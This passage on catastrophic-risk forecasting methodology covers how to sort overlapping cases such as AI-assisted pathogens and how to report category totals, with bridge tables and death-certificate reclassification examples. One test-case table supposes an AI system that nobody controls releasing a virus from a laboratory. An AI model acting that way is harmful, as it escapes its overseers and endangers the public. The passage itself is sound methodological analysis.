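Catastrophic-risk assessments also have to assign cases that fit more than one category, but they have no death certificates to reexamine. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed six threats at the request of the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND, the research organisation that published the assessment, used the same six in *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, a survey of the American public.

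The pandemic category includes natural outbreaks and those resulting from synthetic biology, the design and alteration of living things. A pathogen that terrorists design with an AI system therefore fits under pandemics. But the chapter on AI also covers pandemics as a possible consequence, so the same case belongs there too. The overlap does no harm in a written review, but adding up a probability for each chapter would count the case twice.

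The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* (2020) instead puts biological and chemical warfare with nuclear warfare under weapons of mass destruction, and covers pandemics separately. If an engineered biological weapon became easier to make, the added danger would count under pandemics on the American list but under weapons of mass destruction on the foundation's. Someone who used the foundation's list for 2020 and the American one for 2024 could mistake this difference in categories for a change in the risk itself.

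According to RAND's newsletter, the assessment found that global catastrophic risk is rising overall and will likely keep rising over the next decade. That conclusion is about total risk, so it doesn't depend on where RAND puts synthetic biology, but a government can't use it alone to decide which danger to work on first.

### From counted deaths to forecasts

A new rule can roughly double a published rate without a comparable change in danger, as happened with maternal mortality. But the maternal mortality figures are not an estimate of how far a new definition would move a forecast of AI risk. The size of the checkbox effect depended on how many deaths doctors had missed and how often they ticked the wrong box, and neither has an obvious equivalent in forecasting.

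Forecasts are also harder to correct afterwards. Researchers could reread certificates from 2015 and apply another rule, but a forecaster who gives 3% for AI usually doesn't list the cases that figure includes. Unless the forecaster also answered under the other rule at the time, nobody can work out what the figure would have been.

The comparison between total deaths and total risk is imperfect because the number of people who died doesn't depend on how the causes are classified, while a forecaster's judgement of total risk may change with the categories in the question, as the experiments on unpacking suggest. A separate forecast of total risk avoids mistakes about where to put an overlap case, but it is still a judgement, and small changes in one danger can go unnoticed in the total, as the 50 lives did in the invented trial.

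A change in categories may be easiest to overlook when forecasters adopt it gradually. If forecasters switch one by one, over several years, to counting AI-made pathogens under AI, the average forecast for AI will rise a little each year. This would look much like growing concern about AI, and there would be no official change of definition on record to explain it.

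## How should categories and a total be reported?

Nobody can restate an old forecast without knowing which cases it included, so good reporting depends mostly on decisions made before anyone gives a number. A careful panel would fix the severity threshold and the period, ask for the total before the parts, publish an attribution rule with test cases, give overlap cases their own cells, include a catch-all category, reconcile the parts with the total, and restate old figures whenever a definition changes. These steps aren't an established standard, but each addresses a problem that forecasters or statisticians have already encountered.

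### Agreeing on the event

The invented panel could make the severity in its forecast of "a global catastrophe in the next fifty years" precise by counting only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that probability estimates must take severity into account. The simplest way is to ask every question at two thresholds, such as the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. In his paper on natural hazards, Baum uses a finer scale, weighting each catastrophe by its long-term harm compared with extinction. These weights would help a government compare a likely disaster with a worse but rarer one. But they depend on whether survivors would rebuild, which experts dispute, so a threshold is easier to apply.

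The panel also has to decide what period its forecasts cover. If it always forecasts the next fifty years, each January's forecast drops one year and adds another at the end. The figure will then rise if the added year is more dangerous than the dropped one, even if nobody has changed their mind. With a fixed end date, the figure falls as the remaining period gets shorter. A 9% risk spread evenly over fifty years shrinks to about 7.3% when forty years remain, although each year is as dangerous as before. Either choice is acceptable if the panel states it and uses it consistently.

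Each member then estimates the chance of at least one such catastrophe from any cause, before seeing a list of causes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked for the total separately. Because an answer can drift towards the one before it, the questions about causes should come some days later, and a few randomly chosen members should answer those questions before estimating the total, as a check. The same people should answer both sets of questions, because medians from different groups may not add up even when each person's estimates are consistent.

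### An attribution rule with test cases

The panel can avoid choosing between its two attribution rules by giving every case two labels. Suppose it decides that a catastrophe originates with AI if it would not have reached the threshold without an AI system. Otherwise, the origin is the earliest other cause on the list. The means of harm is whatever kills most of the victims. Members try out the rule on some test cases:

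| Test case | Origin | Means of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make a pathogen that they could not have made without an AI system | AI | Pathogen |
| Terrorists use an AI system to save a few weeks on a pathogen that they could have made anyway | Pathogens | Pathogen |
| An AI system that nobody controls releases a virus from a laboratory | AI | Pathogen |
| A warning system that runs on AI reports a false attack, and a government launches its missiles | AI | Nuclear weapons |
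| A natural pandemic destabilises two countries, which then fight a nuclear war | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons |

Members should label the cases independently and then compare answers. If only half of them think the second case originates with AI, their AI forecasts would cover different events, and it is better to find that out before they forecast. The exercise can also reveal gaps in the panel's list of five kinds. The list has no place for the last case, a nuclear war that a pandemic sets off, so that case goes into the catch-all category until somebody estimates it separately.

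### One table for both ways of sorting

The panel's total of 10% in the second year covered only the five kinds on its list. Suppose it now adds a catch-all category and gives it 1%, another invented figure. The second year then looks like this, with origins in the rows and means of harm in the columns:

| Origin | AI by other means | Pathogen | Nuclear weapons | Anything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
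| AI | 4% | 2% | 1% | – | 7% |
| Pathogens | – | 2% | – | – | 2% |
| Nuclear war | – | – | 1% | – | 1% |
| Anything else | – | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Sum | 4% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

A dash marks a combination that can't occur or that the panel hasn't estimated separately. "AI by other means" is what the panel's original list called "AI alone". The sums on the right are the figures by originating cause, and those at the bottom are the figures by means of harm. Each set adds up to 11%. A hospital planner can use the 4% for pathogens and an AI regulator can use the 7% for AI, and the table shows that these two figures share 2 percentage points.

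Next, the panel compares the sum of the parts with the total it asked for at the start. Suppose the parts sum to 11% but members had put the total at 13%. Multiplying every cell by 13/11 would close the gap, but it would raise "AI by other means" from 4% to 4.7%, a figure nobody believes. Adding the extra 2 points to the catch-all category would triple it with no better justification. The panel would do better to show each member the gap between their own two answers and let them revise whichever they trust less. If a gap remains, the panel should report the total as 11% to 13%. It should also publish the original answers so that readers can see how much members changed them.

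### A bridge between two years

A bridge is a table that starts with an old figure, ends with a new one, and has a row for each reason they differ. The panel's first-year figures sorted catastrophes by originating cause and had no catch-all category. The second-year figures sort them by means of harm:

| | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 as published | 6% | 2% | 1% | – | 9% |
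| Overlap cases moved | −3 | +2 | +1 | – | 0 |
| Catch-all category added | – | – | – | +1 | +1 |
| Year 1 restated | 3% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Changes in the panel's judgement | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Year 2 as published | 4% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

The figure for AI fell by 2 points because reclassification took away 3 and greater concern added 1. The bridge also shows that half of the total's rise from 9% to 11%, which readers might otherwise misinterpret, comes from counting causes that the panel used to leave out. The total therefore needs restating too when the list covers more than before.

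Moving overlap cases must leave the total unchanged, so its row in the table must add up to zero. If the three teams had each left the overlap cases to someone else, the row would have added up to −3, and anyone checking the table would have noticed the error.

The last change in the bridge is a change in what the panel believes, which may not match a change in the danger. Its size can also depend on which year the panel restates. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted pathogen had also risen, from 2% to 3%. If risks were sorted by means of harm, the AI estimate would still have risen by 1 point, from 3% to 4%, and the other point would appear under pathogens. If they were sorted by originating cause, the AI estimate would have risen by 2 points, from 6% to 8%. Both results are correct, and a panel that keeps its cells can publish both by grouping the cells each way before adding them up.

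Some past estimates can't be reconstructed from the cells. If the panel didn't ask about other causes in the first year, members have to remember what they would have said. The same problem arises if the panel changes what counts as "AI-assisted", because this moves a boundary inside a cell. Whenever a definition changes, members should answer under both the old and new versions in the same year.

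### One death certificate, two classifications

Health statisticians do something very similar. Countries sort causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases, which has been revised about every ten years since 1900. For deaths from 1999 onwards, the United States moved from the ninth version, with about 5,000 categories, to the tenth, with about 8,000.

The classification assigns each death to its underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it. Pneumonia is a typical case of overlap between categories, because it often kills people already weakened by another illness. The tenth version treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than the ninth did, so it counts more of these deaths under heart disease, stroke or cancer.

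To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, and classified them under the new version as well as the old one. For each cause they then calculated

*comparability ratio = deaths under the new version / deaths under the old version*

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982, meaning that about 30% of these deaths moved elsewhere. Multiplying an old count by the ratio restates it under the new rules, which gives this bridge (the 1999 count is preliminary):

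| | Deaths from influenza and pneumonia |
|---|---|
| 1998, old version | 91,871 |
| Reclassification | −27,727 |
| 1998 restated | 64,144 |
| Remaining change | −458 |
| 1999, new version | 63,686 |

The published number fell by 30.7% in a year, but by only 0.7% after the statisticians removed the effect of the new rules. A health minister who knew only the published numbers might have credited a vaccination campaign with saving 28,000 lives.

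The same study shows why test cases are useful. Under the new version, a death could count as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate stated that the vehicle was a motor vehicle. On that reading, the ratio was 0.8527, a 15% fall in counted deaths. American officials then decided to count ambiguous cases if the accident happened on a road or highway, which raised the ratio to 0.9754 and removed most of the apparent improvement in road safety.

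Ratios have limits that would also apply to forecasts. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that no cases moved between categories. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both versions, probably because as many deaths moved in as out. A ratio can also go out of date. Alzheimer's disease had a ratio of 1.5536, mainly because the new version also counted deaths that doctors had described as Alzheimer's-type dementia. Doctors used such terms more often each year, so Anderson and colleagues thought the right ratio was at least 1.69 for 1998 and might reach 1.9 for 1999. The CDC adds that a national ratio may not suit a particular age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes differs between groups.

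In the first year, the panel's figure for AI is 6% by originating cause and 3% by means of harm, a ratio of 0.5. In the second year, AI by originating cause is 7%, so applying the ratio gives 3.5% by means of harm, but the correct figure is 4%. The estimate is too low because AI by other means grew while the overlap cases stayed the same. Reporting overlap cases in separate cells avoids this error, so a panel needs ratios only for old forecasts that have no such cells.

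Deaths that people disagree about are the hardest to classify twice. In the 1996 study, computer programs did most of the classifying and rejected about 20% of the year's certificates. Staff had time to classify only a few of these by hand. The programs routinely rejected maternal deaths, so the study gives no ratio for them. Forecasters would probably also find questions about overlap cases the hardest to answer twice.

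### Evidence for each step

Double classification has the longest record. American statisticians have published comparability studies since at least the fifth version of the classification, which came into use in 1939. This is good evidence that the technique works for counted deaths. It may work less well for forecasts, because a death certificate stays the same under both classifications, while a forecaster who answers under two definitions on the same day may adjust one answer to fit the other.

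The tournament showed that people can forecast a total separately, but nobody knows yet whether their total was more accurate than the sum of their parts. In the experiment with diagrams of car failures, people gave too little probability to "all other problems" when branches were missing from the diagram, so a catch-all category is necessary but may be too small. Some methods of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts made them more accurate and another made them less accurate, which is a reason to keep the original answers.

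A forecast needs a fixed severity and period to identify an event, so no experiment is needed to justify specifying them. Overlapping categories need separate cells because adding their probabilities would count the overlap more than once. The support for using test cases in forecasting comes from argument and from the comparison with road accidents.

None of these studies tests whether such a table would prevent false reassurance. A fairly cheap experiment could show one group of readers only that the figure for AI had fallen from 6% to 4%, show another group the table, and ask both whether AI had become more dangerous. Some readers might find the table so confusing that they remember only that the figure fell.

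### Is the total only a vaguer guess?

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from any cause means thinking about asteroids, viruses and AI at once, and an expert on one may know little about the others. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them. They rated individual opinion low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. They prefer that assessors who rely on opinion at least divide the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judge each one.

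Some published totals are hardly forecasts. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, trace a widely cited figure for the risk of human extinction to the economist Nicholas Stern, who chose it to set the highest rate at which he thought a government could justify discounting the welfare of future people.

The objection is a good reason not to publish a total alone, but the parts can be just as vague. All the sources on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on opinion. Even a model may not help much. Two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research used the same simple model and differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Adding up the parts doesn't remove their uncertainty. If the risk from AI by other means could be from 1% to 10%, the panel's sum could be from 8% to 17%, even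 if every other cell were exactly right.

A separately estimated total is useful because its errors differ from those in the sum of the categories. People who estimate each cause separately tend to give probabilities that add up to too much, while people who estimate the total directly tend to forget some causes. If a panel gets 11% by one method and 13% by the other, its figures are at least roughly consistent. If it gets 11% and 40%, readers have reason not to rely on either.

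### Finding the risks that people can reduce

A finance ministry can't tell from a total of 11% what to spend money on. Rowe and Beard distinguish between using probabilities to predict events, to set priorities and to help different groups work together. Setting priorities may need only a ranking of the risks, while cooperation may need only a rough limit that everyone accepts. By this reasoning, a total is most useful for deciding how seriously to take catastrophes overall, and estimates for each category are more useful for dividing the budget.

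Publishing both the categories and the total meets most of the objection, but neither shows how much a given measure would reduce the risk. Suppose one programme could prevent a twentieth of the catastrophes in the 4% category, and another could prevent half of those in a 1% category. The first would reduce the total by 0.2 percentage points and the second by 0.5. A ministry therefore also needs an estimate of what each measure would achieve. Fault trees can help because they trace a disaster back through the failures that could lead to it.

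### Numbers for unknown causes

The estimate for the catch-all category is the least reliable in the table, because nobody can model an unidentified danger. Rowe and Beard found that a report by the Global Challenges Foundation took its probability for unknown risks from a single source, Sandberg and Bostrom's informal survey of conference attendees. Someone who read only the report might have assumed the number came from an analysis.

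Leaving out the category for unknown causes assigns them a probability of zero, which isn't based on a model either, so it doesn't make the total more rigorous. The panel can report both totals, 10% for the causes it named and 11% with unknown causes included, and explain that the additional percentage point is a guess.

A catch-all category also needs watching from year to year. When scientists identify a new danger, part of the catch-all should move to a named category, and the named risks will appear to have grown. In American death statistics, the old classification put end-stage kidney disease under an unspecified disorder, which statisticians grouped with "all other diseases", while the new one counts it as kidney failure. This was the main reason why recorded deaths from kidney failure rose by 29% when the same death certificates were reclassified. A bridge between the old and new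 categories would show such a move.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A table that adds up exactly can look more reliable than it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

*P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)*

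In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. For that reader, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Their 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

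Ord and colleagues note that the correction hardly matters for larger probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. It could matter more for the panel's forecasts, which rest on judgement and could easily have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose that chance is 20%. The panel's total of 11% would rise to 14.8% if the risk given a flaw were 30%, or fall to 9.2% if it were 2%. Almost any error in a tiny estimate means the true risk is higher, but an error in the panel's 11% could mean it is higher or lower. The panel should therefore give a range and leave out the decimal places.

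This allowance for error covers both causes missing from the list and mistakes about the causes on it, while the catch-all category covers only the missing causes. A panel that uses both should check that it hasn't counted missing causes twice.

### Risks that interact

Few catastrophes have a single, clear cause, as Baum argued about natural hazards, but sorting them into exclusive cells suggests that each does. Beard and colleagues similarly describe global catastrophes as combinations of a triggering event, a collapse that spreads it around the world and a failure to limit the damage. Adding cells for combinations of causes can't fully solve the problem. Three causes give seven combinations, counting each cause alone, but ten give 1,023, which is too many for any panel to forecast sensibly.

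A Bayesian network represents such interactions better. It is a diagram of events in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it directly. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI causes a severe international crisis, and that the chance of nuclear war is 1% without a crisis and 5% with one. The overall chance of war is then

*75% × 1% + 25% × 5% = 2%*

Without AI, the risk would have been 1%. The panel's attribution rule therefore assigns 1 point to nuclear war alone and 1 point to wars that AI triggers, as in its table. The network also shows two ways to cut the risk by half a point, neither of which appears in the table. Governments could halve the chance of a crisis, or they could handle crises better and so lower the chance that one leads to war from 5% to 3%.

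Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks high for handling uncertainty but low for accessibility, because they require a lot of knowledge and skill. They also found that nobody had yet used the networks directly to study existential risk. When there is little evidence, the results depend heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities. If a good network exists, a panel can use it to calculate the cells. Otherwise, forecasters will have to fill in the cells by judgement, and should treat them as a record of how they counted each catastrophe rather than an explanation of how it would happen.
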